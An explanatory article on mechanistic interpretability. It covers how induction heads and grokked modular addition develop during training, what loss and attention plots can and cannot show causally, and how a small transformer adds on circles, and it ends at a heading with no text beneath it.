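# Induction heads and grokked modular addition: what the training plots show and what was causally tested

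## Induction heads, grokking and what a training plot can prove

Induction heads and grokking both appear while a neural network trains. An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more probable the next time "Mrs" appears. In grokking, a network learns its training examples early, does no better than chance on unseen examples for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets those right too. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described induction heads in very small models. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, reported and named the delayed learning.

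Induction heads and grokked modular addition are standard examples in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. They are unusual because researchers understand the finished mechanism fairly well and can also follow its development, usually by plotting it against training time. When a plot shows an internal structure and a skill developing together, other evidence is needed to determine whether the structure causes the skill, even though the plot alone can persuade readers that it does. The same would be true of a plot that seemed to show a large model acquiring a belief.

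### Tokens, loss and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a lower probability gives a higher loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. A loss curve shows the average loss over many tokens as training proceeds.

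Training loss is averaged over so many tokens that it hides most of what a model learns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) remark in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on a loss curve. Induction heads are an exception, since their formation coincides with a visible bump. To study smaller changes, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training that they can test later. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 training steps. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each larger model, up to 13 billion parameters, at intervals that doubled each time, and they warn that the shape of those curves is harder to judge.

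### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position in the text. This vector starts as a learned code for the token itself, and every layer then adds something to it:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so what an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

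Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position up to and including i, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and an output step writes the result into the residual stream at i. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine which positions a head attends to, are separable from the values and output step, which determine what it copies.

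The other part of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues studied "attention-only" models, without MLPs, of at most two layers, and they describe this omission as a major weakness of their work.

### The induction circuit on "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs"

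Olsson and colleagues illustrate induction heads with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears more than once. This example treats "Dursley" as one token, although it spans several and the procedure below runs once for each. Suppose "Mrs" is at position 10, "Dursley" is at position 11, and a second "Mrs" is at position 60, where the model has to predict what follows.

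1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At position 11 it copies the identity of "Mrs" into the residual stream, so that the vector there now encodes two facts: the token here is "Dursley", and its predecessor was "Mrs". The same thing happens at every other position, in parallel.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at position 60 from the current token, "Mrs". It forms its keys from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote, so each key encodes a predecessor. The query matches the key at position 11, and the head attends there.
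3. The head copies the token at position 11 and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The keys are shifted by one place, so the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Without the shift, it would attend to the earlier "Mrs" at position 10 and copy it, producing "Mrs Mrs". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

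This procedure does not depend on what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English is useless on such text, but the heads still attended to the right positions. Olsson and colleagues used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raises that token's probability.

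The procedure can also lead to wrong predictions. In the same paragraph, "Mrs Potter" first appears after two instances of "Mrs Dursley", and Olsson and colleagues found that their model got worse at predicting that first "Mrs Potter" while induction heads were forming during training. A general improvement in the model's English would be unlikely to cause this.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

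In a one-layer model, the key at position 11 can reflect only the token there and its place in the text. The attention score is therefore the same whether the word before "Dursley" was "Mrs" or "Mr", so the head cannot pick out the occurrence that followed "Mrs". It would need an earlier component to copy the preceding word's identity to position 11, which an ordinary one-layer model doesn't have.

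One-layer models rely on what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are learned associations among an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly did a form of copying, in which a token that has appeared becomes more likely to appear again wherever training statistics make it plausible. This limited mechanism produces odd errors. A head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because separate factors determine where the head attends and which tokens it promotes.

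Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. They use a game in which Alice holds a string of k bits and Bob holds an index. Alice may send one message, after which Bob must name the bit at his index. Since Alice does not know the index, she has to send at least k bits. The game can be written as a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with markers chosen by Bob. He puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A model that performs induction will answer the final question mark with the bit Bob wants.

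In a one-layer model, each position contributes to the final answer a term that depends only on its own token and place. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her bits without knowing where Bob put his marker, and send him the totals. A previous-token head would prevent this, because the vectors at her positions would then depend on Bob's markers. If the model has h heads, vectors of width m and numbers of p bits, the length of her message is proportional to h × m × p, so that product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant width and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for patterns in which the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding ones.

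The theorem is weaker in practice than the paper's title suggests. The one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads and a width of 768, and it read texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, the product of heads, width and precision is about 147,000, well above the text length, so the bound does not rule out a model of that size solving the task in some contrived way. The evidence against this is experimental. No induction heads formed in that model, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task while two-layer ones succeeded.

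### Grokking on arithmetic tables

The second case uses modular addition instead of natural language. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 plus 50 makes 13. Its full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, few enough for a network to memorise any portion of them, so the question is whether it can fill in the entries it has never seen.

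Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters (not counting the token embeddings) on tables of this kind. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no digits and no indication that 14 comes after 13. They trained it on a random fraction of the equations and kept the rest for validation, which tests the network on examples it has not seen.

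Their most striking run used division modulo 97, with half of the equations for training. Accuracy on the training equations came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen equations barely rose until step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. Loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by that measure the network got worse before it improved. Division modulo 97 is closely related to modular addition, because every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one particular number, and dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents modulo 96. A network that sees only arbitrary symbols cannot tell that division from the subtraction.

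The size of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues gave this run ten times their usual number of steps and switched off weight decay, a standard pull of all weights towards zero, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Elsewhere they found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. The amount of data mattered just as much. On a related task, multiplying permutations of five objects, when the network had about a quarter of the table to learn from, each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together, with little delay. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, networks never generalised, even with 95% of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced grokking on images,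 language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic, which suggests that the delay is not a property of modular arithmetic itself.

Power and colleagues also examined the output weights of networks trained on modular addition. They plotted these weights, one vector per number, in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. For some networks the numbers fell along a ring, where adding 8 to a number gave the next one. This was the first sign that such a network might use circles in its computation, and later researchers recovered a full algorithm from the weights.

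The two cases differ in where the abrupt change appears. The language models that Olsson and colleagues studied never saw the same text twice, so memorising it was of little use, and the change appears in the ordinary training loss. In a grokking run, the change appears only in performance on held-out equations, long after training accuracy has levelled off.

### Four questions for a training plot

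A plot over training can invite any of four conclusions, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Is the structure there?
2. Does the finished model use it?
3. Did its formation produce the change in behaviour?
4. Could the plot have predicted the change?

The easiest claim to establish is that a structure exists. Researchers can read the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did, or run a direct test such as the one on repeated random tokens. A behavioural test doesn't show which circuit produces the behaviour, though. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second kind of induction head, which also scores high but uses a different circuit. In this kind, the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs", and the later head moves one place forward from it. The ring found by Power and colleagues likewise showed that the output weights had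 a circular arrangement, but not whether the network's answers depended on it.

To test whether a trained model uses a component, researchers ablate it. They delete the component, or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure how much worse the model does. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and call them "by far our strongest evidence".

There is strong evidence that the models use these components, but it cannot show that a component's formation brought a skill about, because an ablation tests a model at one moment and formation happens over the course of training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small two-layer transformer that had learned an in-context task to 99.99% accuracy. When the researchers cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, but left the second layer's input unchanged,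 accuracy dropped only to 99.98%. Judging by the finished model alone, the path would seem irrelevant. But when the researchers made the same cut at earlier checkpoints, they found that these heads had been lowering the loss through that path, perhaps by way of skip-trigrams.

Conversely, a component that is indispensable at the end of training may have taken over a job that something else did when the skill first appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports cases in which an algorithm persists while the components that carry it out change. Running ablations at every checkpoint shows what the model depends on at each point in training, but not what training would have built if the component had never formed. Another mechanism might have produced the same skill at the same time.

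Only a training intervention speaks to that. Researchers change the architecture, the data, the loss or the optimiser, or hold some component fixed, then train again and compare the result with an unaltered run. Olsson and colleagues did this with what they call smeared keys. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

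Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The blend supplies what a previous-token head would otherwise provide, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and in two-layer models the improvement came earlier. Barez and colleagues mention a similar experiment on models that fill in masked words, in which suppressing a grammatical attention pattern during training delayed the grammatical skill that normally follows it.

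Olsson and colleagues rate their smeared-key result below their ablations, as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. That ranking makes sense for their claim that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from context. For the claim that the formation of the heads produced that ability, the smeared-key result is the stronger evidence, and ablations of a finished model don't test the claim.

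To predict an abrupt change in behaviour, researchers could use a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before the abrupt change and has a causal link to it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive such a measure from the finished mechanism and then compute it for old checkpoints, so they already know what the network will learn when they decide what to plot. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective in this way. A proper test would fix the measure and the alarm level beforehand, apply them to a new run during training, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings. A measure could fail this test even if it tracked the cause of the change. Induction heads form in the same window of training in which the use of context improves, so a curve of their formation gives very little notice of the improvement, even if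 they are its whole cause.

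## What the training plots show when induction heads form

The plots that tie induction heads to in-context learning come from 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues followed through training. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, half with MLPs and half without. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained only on internet books. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the last four were part of the smeared-key experiment. In all the ordinary models with more than one layer, several measurements changed together during a short period early in training, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. Each measurement reduces a model's behaviour to a few numbers and leaves out the rest, which limits the conclusions its plot can support.

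### A bump in the loss

The training loss curve normally falls fast at first and then steadily flattens. In models with at least two layers, the loss falls faster again for a while, which leaves a small bump in the curve. One-layer models have no bump, and the curves of the small deeper models first separate from the one-layer curve at the bump. Olsson and colleagues' six-layer model with MLPs also has a loss spike that they could not explain, although they describe the bump as the only place where the curve departs from steady flattening.

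Each point on the curve is an average over 10,000 texts, with one randomly chosen token from each. The average doesn't show which predictions improved, because a large gain on a few tokens and a slight gain on all of them can produce the same bump. Measured against the logarithm of the amount of training, loss also fell faster in large models than in small ones before the bump, and more slowly afterwards. Olsson and colleagues were not looking for this reversal and had no explanation for it.

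### The in-context learning score

To isolate the use of earlier text, Olsson and colleagues computed an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. They sometimes reverse the subtraction. In the order given here, a higher score means the model benefits more from the text between those two tokens.

The score was below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 after it. Because a difference in nats is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a score of 0.15 means that the probability on the correct token is typically 1.16 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, and a score of 0.4 means that it is typically 1.5 times as high. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final score forms in the window. They chose positions 50 and 500 more or less arbitrarily, but the jump does not depend on that choice. Before the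 window, loss hardly improved beyond the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling well past that point.

After the phase change, the score stays at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and it is much the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The score is the difference between loss at the 50th token and loss at the 500th, so this early advantage cancels out. The score also hides improvement during training, because loss keeps falling by about the same amount at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suspect that these later gains are harder to achieve and may need additional mechanisms, so a flat score doesn't show that induction heads still account for most in-context learning. They consider their claim about induction heads better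 supported for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

The score also does not distinguish between very different uses of context. A model can raise it by repeating a name, picking up an author's style or working out a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a measure that did not depend on which tasks they chose.

### Attention on repeated random tokens

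The prefix-matching score is computed separately for each head. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. For each head, they measured the average share of attention that goes from a token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences, then averaged the result over ten such sequences. The plots show one line per head, and some of the lines rise abruptly during the phase change, except in one-layer models, where none do.

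Part of this abruptness comes from the softmax function, which converts attention scores into shares of attention. Suppose the correct position competes with 100 others that all have the same score. If its score equals theirs, it receives about 1% of the attention. It receives 10% once its score is 2.4 higher than theirs, and 90% once it is 6.8 higher. If that advantage grew at a constant rate during training, the prefix-matching score would stay near zero for the first third of the time it takes to reach 90%, then climb quickly. A sharp rise in the plot is therefore compatible with a gradual change in the weights.

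The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on random tokens, but not what it does with the information or what it contributes on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, which they measure with a separate copying score from −1 to 1. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next.

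### Single words in *Harry Potter*

Olsson and colleagues also compared the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes involved repeated words. For instance, "The Dursleys" spans four tokens and appears several times. Its last token, "leys", became much easier to predict during the phase change, while the first "Mrs Potter" did not.

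This plot comes closer than the others to showing how the models' behaviour changed. Predictions got better where the rule "repeat what followed last time" gives the right answer, and worse where it gives the wrong one. But any mechanism that follows the rule would produce the same pattern, so the plot doesn't show that the heads caused the change. The paragraph the models were predicting also repeats names unusually often. Olsson and colleagues chose it for fun and treat it as an anecdote.

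### The path of per-token losses

A more systematic version uses 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. Olsson and colleagues treat a model's losses on these tokens at each checkpoint as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The point traces a path as training proceeds. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points are most spread out, then plot the path along the first two. They run the analysis on all twelve small models together, and separately on the six full-scale ones. The paths of models with more than one layer turn sharply during the phase change, but the one-layer path does not.

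This kind of picture needs care, because principal component analysis produces smooth, curving paths even from pure noise. Imagine a walk of T steps in a space with very many dimensions, where every step goes in a random direction. The steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. That is enough to determine the result of the analysis. For a long walk, the position along component k after t steps is

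position along component k ∝ cos(πkt / T)

and the component's share of the total variance is proportional to 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, the first component accounts for 6/π², or 61%, of the variance, and the second for 15%. If x and y are the first two positions, scaled to run between −1 and 1, then y = 2x² − 1. A random walk therefore appears as a parabola, with a single bend halfway through, and the two components drawn capture three quarters of the variance. A tidy path with one turn is not evidence of an event by itself.

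The turn that Olsson and colleagues found is harder to explain as an artifact of the method. It is sharp, and in the small models it comes well before the middle of training. The timing is weak evidence, because real training makes its largest changes early, which would make a turn produced by the method appear earlier too. The one-layer model is better evidence, because it went through the same training and analysis without turning. A simulated random walk with realistic step sizes would show how much of the turn comes from the method. Even a genuine turn would show only that training began to improve different predictions, not what inside the model was responsible.

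### Two dates for one window

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in their main discussion, but between about 1 and 3 billion in their description of the small models. They do not reconcile the two ranges.

The difference matters when looking for outside causes, because a scheduled change in training settings could disturb every curve at once. In the small models, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose until 1.5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues reduced the weight decay at about 5 billion. A window that opens at 1 billion tokens overlaps with the rising learning rate, and one that closes at 5 billion touches the change in weight decay. They conclude that no scheduled change drives the phase change. The one-layer models support this conclusion, since they had the same schedule but no phase change. The rising learning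 rate may still have affected when the phase change happened.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" marks the window on its plots according to how fast the in-context learning score was changing, so the score was bound to jump there. The evidence comes from the other curves, which weren't used to choose the window but changed in the same place.

How closely the curves appear to coincide also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. The small models have one every 50 million tokens, or about 40 in a window of 2 billion. Most of the full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. With so few checkpoints, changes that happened one after another could easily look simultaneous, and the plots cannot show which came first.

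### Why the curves might move together

Olsson and colleagues argue convincingly that two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. But the 34 models are far from 34 independent trials. The researchers trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset read the same texts in the same order. An unusual run of texts could in principle have triggered the change in all of them at the same time. The models trained on internet books went through a similar phase change, which makes this explanation unlikely but does not rule it out.

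A common internal cause is the more serious possibility. An induction head relies on an earlier head's output, a dependence known as composition. If a model learns to combine its layers at this point in training, other two-step mechanisms could form alongside induction heads, and the in-context learning score would include the benefit of all of them. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads available for other combinations. Comparison with one-layer models cannot rule this out, because they have no composition of any kind.

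"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore rates the co-occurrence of these changes as medium, correlational evidence for models of every size. Researchers need head ablations and changes to training, such as smeared keys, to separate the effects of induction heads from those of whatever else forms alongside them.

### What sets the date

Later work has clarified why so many models changed at the same time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts a model reads before each update (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens in each text (the context size, C). Most of their models had two layers and 50 million parameters. They dated the emergence of induction heads to the first bend in the curve of the highest prefix-matching score, and fitted a formula:

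tokens at emergence ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 texts per update, it gives about 407 million tokens, but only 776 updates. With a larger batch, induction heads form after fewer updates but more text.

Model size made no significant difference to the timing, up to 7 billion parameters. The models in Olsson and colleagues' plots shared a context size and, at least up to the phase change, processed about the same number of tokens per update, so the formula would put the change at the same point whether a model had two layers or forty. The agreement between small and large models therefore mostly reflects their common set-up, and each additional size is weaker confirmation than it seems. But the results also weaken the worry about shared data. Aoyama and colleagues could shift the timing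 a long way by changing the batch, and repeating six of their configurations with new random seeds hardly shifted it, so no particular stretch of text can be the general cause.

The formula from Aoyama and colleagues fits their own runs closely, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times. Over such a wide range of times, the correlation can be that high even when individual predictions are well off. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which read about a million tokens per update in texts of 8,192 tokens each, the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the phase change starts at about 1 billion. Those texts are longer than any Aoyama and colleagues used in training, and the slowly rising learning rate may have delayed the phase change further.

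Whether induction heads form depends on whether the training data makes copying useful for prediction. Aoyama and colleagues generated text, controlling how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. When recurring tokens filled a tenth of all positions, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time.

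The formula also comes closer to a forecast than the other plots do, because it can be calculated from the training configuration alone, before training starts. But it gives no information about the state of a particular model. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at continuing repeated sequences rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, which measures attention, but that the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the score. Accuracy counts only the top guess, so it does not change if the correct token climbs from last place among 50,257 to second. An internal measure may therefore seem to give early warning partly because the measure of behaviour is coarse.

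### Attention sinks and heads that fade

Many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. If sinks and induction heads formed together, a general reorganisation of attention would plausibly explain both. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked both in three public models. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each, while OLMoE has 7 billion but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit when it gave the expected position at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline position, and as a sink when it favoured the first token by a factor of 30.

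| Model | Three induction heads | Sinks in 10% of heads | Sinks in 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE the two transitions are 10 to 20 times apart in tokens. The order seems right for those two models, but the ratio depends on the choice of milestones. Xu compares the point at which the first three induction heads appear with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. If the second milestone is set at 10% of heads instead, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two.

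The dates for induction heads are probably also too late. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed long before. Aoyama and colleagues suspected that even OLMo's earliest checkpoint comes after the transition. Xu's figures partly support this, because one of the three heads in OLMo's final induction circuit was already over the threshold at 2 billion tokens. For Pythia, the main series has no measurements between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check at about 2.1 billion found a head at 125 times the baseline. With only one training run per model, the exact dates are not very reliable.

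These results help only a little with the problem of a common cause. Attention sinks spread mostly after induction heads appear, so attention does not reorganise all at once. But in Pythia and OLMoE, large numbers of previous-token heads appear at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, and other composed heads could be forming then too.

Xu also tested every head separately at each checkpoint and found that the heads in the induction circuit change during training. Only about a third of the heads in either the earliest or the final circuit belonged to both. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. In Pythia, removing the heads that later faded lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points when those heads first formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training. A plot of only the final model's induction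 heads would miss these early ones, although much of the skill depended on them when it first appeared.

A head can remain part of the mechanism after its score fades. One of the early OLMoE heads came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after that occurrence, so the usual attention test for induction heads would not find it. Removing this head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, on a test where the intact model scored only 4 to 5%.

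Xu also suggests a possible early signal, the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across 2,000 test sequences. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens, the head's attention to the expected position was still less than 4 times the baseline. The ratio rose before attention to the expected position did in all ten of the final induction heads that Xu examined. Xu selected these heads because they had become induction heads, so the result doesn't show how often the ratio rises in heads that don't. Attention sinks and some heads in the first two layers also have high ratios, so a rise indicates that a head is specialising, but not what it is specialising in.

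### Abrupt circuits under a smooth curve

The loss bump made induction heads easy to notice, but a model can change internally without one. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a problem that copying cannot solve. The model sees four labeled items and must label a fifth, different item. Each of three tasks assigns different labels to the same items, so the model must infer the task from the examples and then produce the label it learned for that task during training.

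With one head in each layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention pattern changed at each of them:

1. At 30 to 40% accuracy, the model ignored the examples and in effect guessed among the three tasks.
2. At about 75%, it attended to the labels in the examples but did not match them with their items.
3. At 100%, the first layer joined each item to its label, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task.

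The second step is surprising because labels without their items seem to carry little information. Minegishi and colleagues explain it using a simpler version with two tasks, each of which gives every item its own label. The fifth item then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the other candidate must be correct. With K items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise, the model has to guess.

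When the model had several heads per layer, different heads took on different patterns in parallel. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, but the measures of attention still changed abruptly. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed these changes. The model is tiny and its items are artificial vectors, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in language models. The measures are also shares of attention, which can jump while the weights change gradually.

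An average curve also doesn't show which training examples matter at each moment. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated the influence of one example on another, meaning how much the loss on the second would change if the first counted for more in training. At a given checkpoint, they sampled many nearby settings of the weights and checked whether the losses on the two examples rose and fell together.

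Their theory treats an abrupt transition as a switch between two solutions. If the model is in the new solution with probability p, the switch adds this term to the covariance of the two losses:

p × (1 − p) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

Each difference is between the old solution and the new one. The term is largest when p is one half, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. The peak is highest for the examples that the transition affects most.

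Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to tell animals from plants before it learned to tell mammals from birds. Giving "dog" more weight helped the network with "sparrow" during the first stage and harmed it during the second. When they removed individual examples for short periods of training, the effect was largest at the estimated peak of influence. In language models, they found that the influence of tokens in repeated patterns changes suddenly at known transitions, but this shows only that the timing coincides. The small-network result is stronger evidence because they changed the training data and measured the effect.

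## How a small transformer adds on a circle, read from its weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a small transformer's weights to explain how it adds on circles like the ring that Power and colleagues had plotted. The paper then tests this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, and those measures are based on this addition algorithm.

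The network adds modulo 113. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and at the equals sign it gives a score, or logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with weight decay. It fitted the training pairs early and generalised to the others after about 10,000 epochs.

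### Addition as rotation

Adding hours on a clock face means adding angles, and the sum wraps around after a full turn, as it does in modular addition. The network adds the same way on circles with 113 places. At frequency k, the number n sits at the angle w × n, where w = 2πk/113, so consecutive numbers are k places apart and need not be neighbours. Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves 56 different circles. This network used five of them, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

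The algorithm has four steps, and the network carries out the first three separately for each key frequency:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

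3. The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every candidate answer c, and use them to compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these cosines over the five frequencies, each with its own weight, to get the score of c.

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

Step 2 is the difficult one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a weight matrix can only scale and add. Attention can multiply, since a head's output is an attention weight times a value. In this network, each head's attention from the equals sign to a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the heads multiply such a wave by values of the same frequency, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The attention of the other two heads varies at frequency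 42, but in opposite directions, so the variations cancel and together these heads only amplify the embedding. The MLP therefore has to supply the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

### 50 + 80 on five circles

The sum of 50 and 80 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. The table gives positions on each circle in 113ths of a turn, followed by the cosine from step 3 for the right answer and for two wrong ones.

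| Frequency | 50 | 80 | Their sum, and 17 | Cosine for 17 | Cosine for 18 | Cosine for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 103 | 12 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 55 | 88 | 30 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 66 | 83 | 36 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | | | | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, for instance, 50 is at position 22 on the circle and 80 is at position 103. These add up to 125, which is one full turn plus 12 places, and 17 is at position 12. The network uses each point's coordinates, its cosine and sine, instead of its position. These are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. The identities in step 2 combine them into 0.79 and 0.62, the coordinates of 17.

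In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, eight steps of 14 places come to 112, one place short of a full turn. The wrong answers 9 and 25 therefore score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, both score −0.99. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, at 2.59 each.

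The solution depends on large output scores as well as the circles. If the network simply added the five cosines, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, would convert that margin into a probability of only about 36% for the right answer. Multiplying each cosine by 7 would reduce the loss to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, close to the trained network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

### The plots that revealed the algorithm

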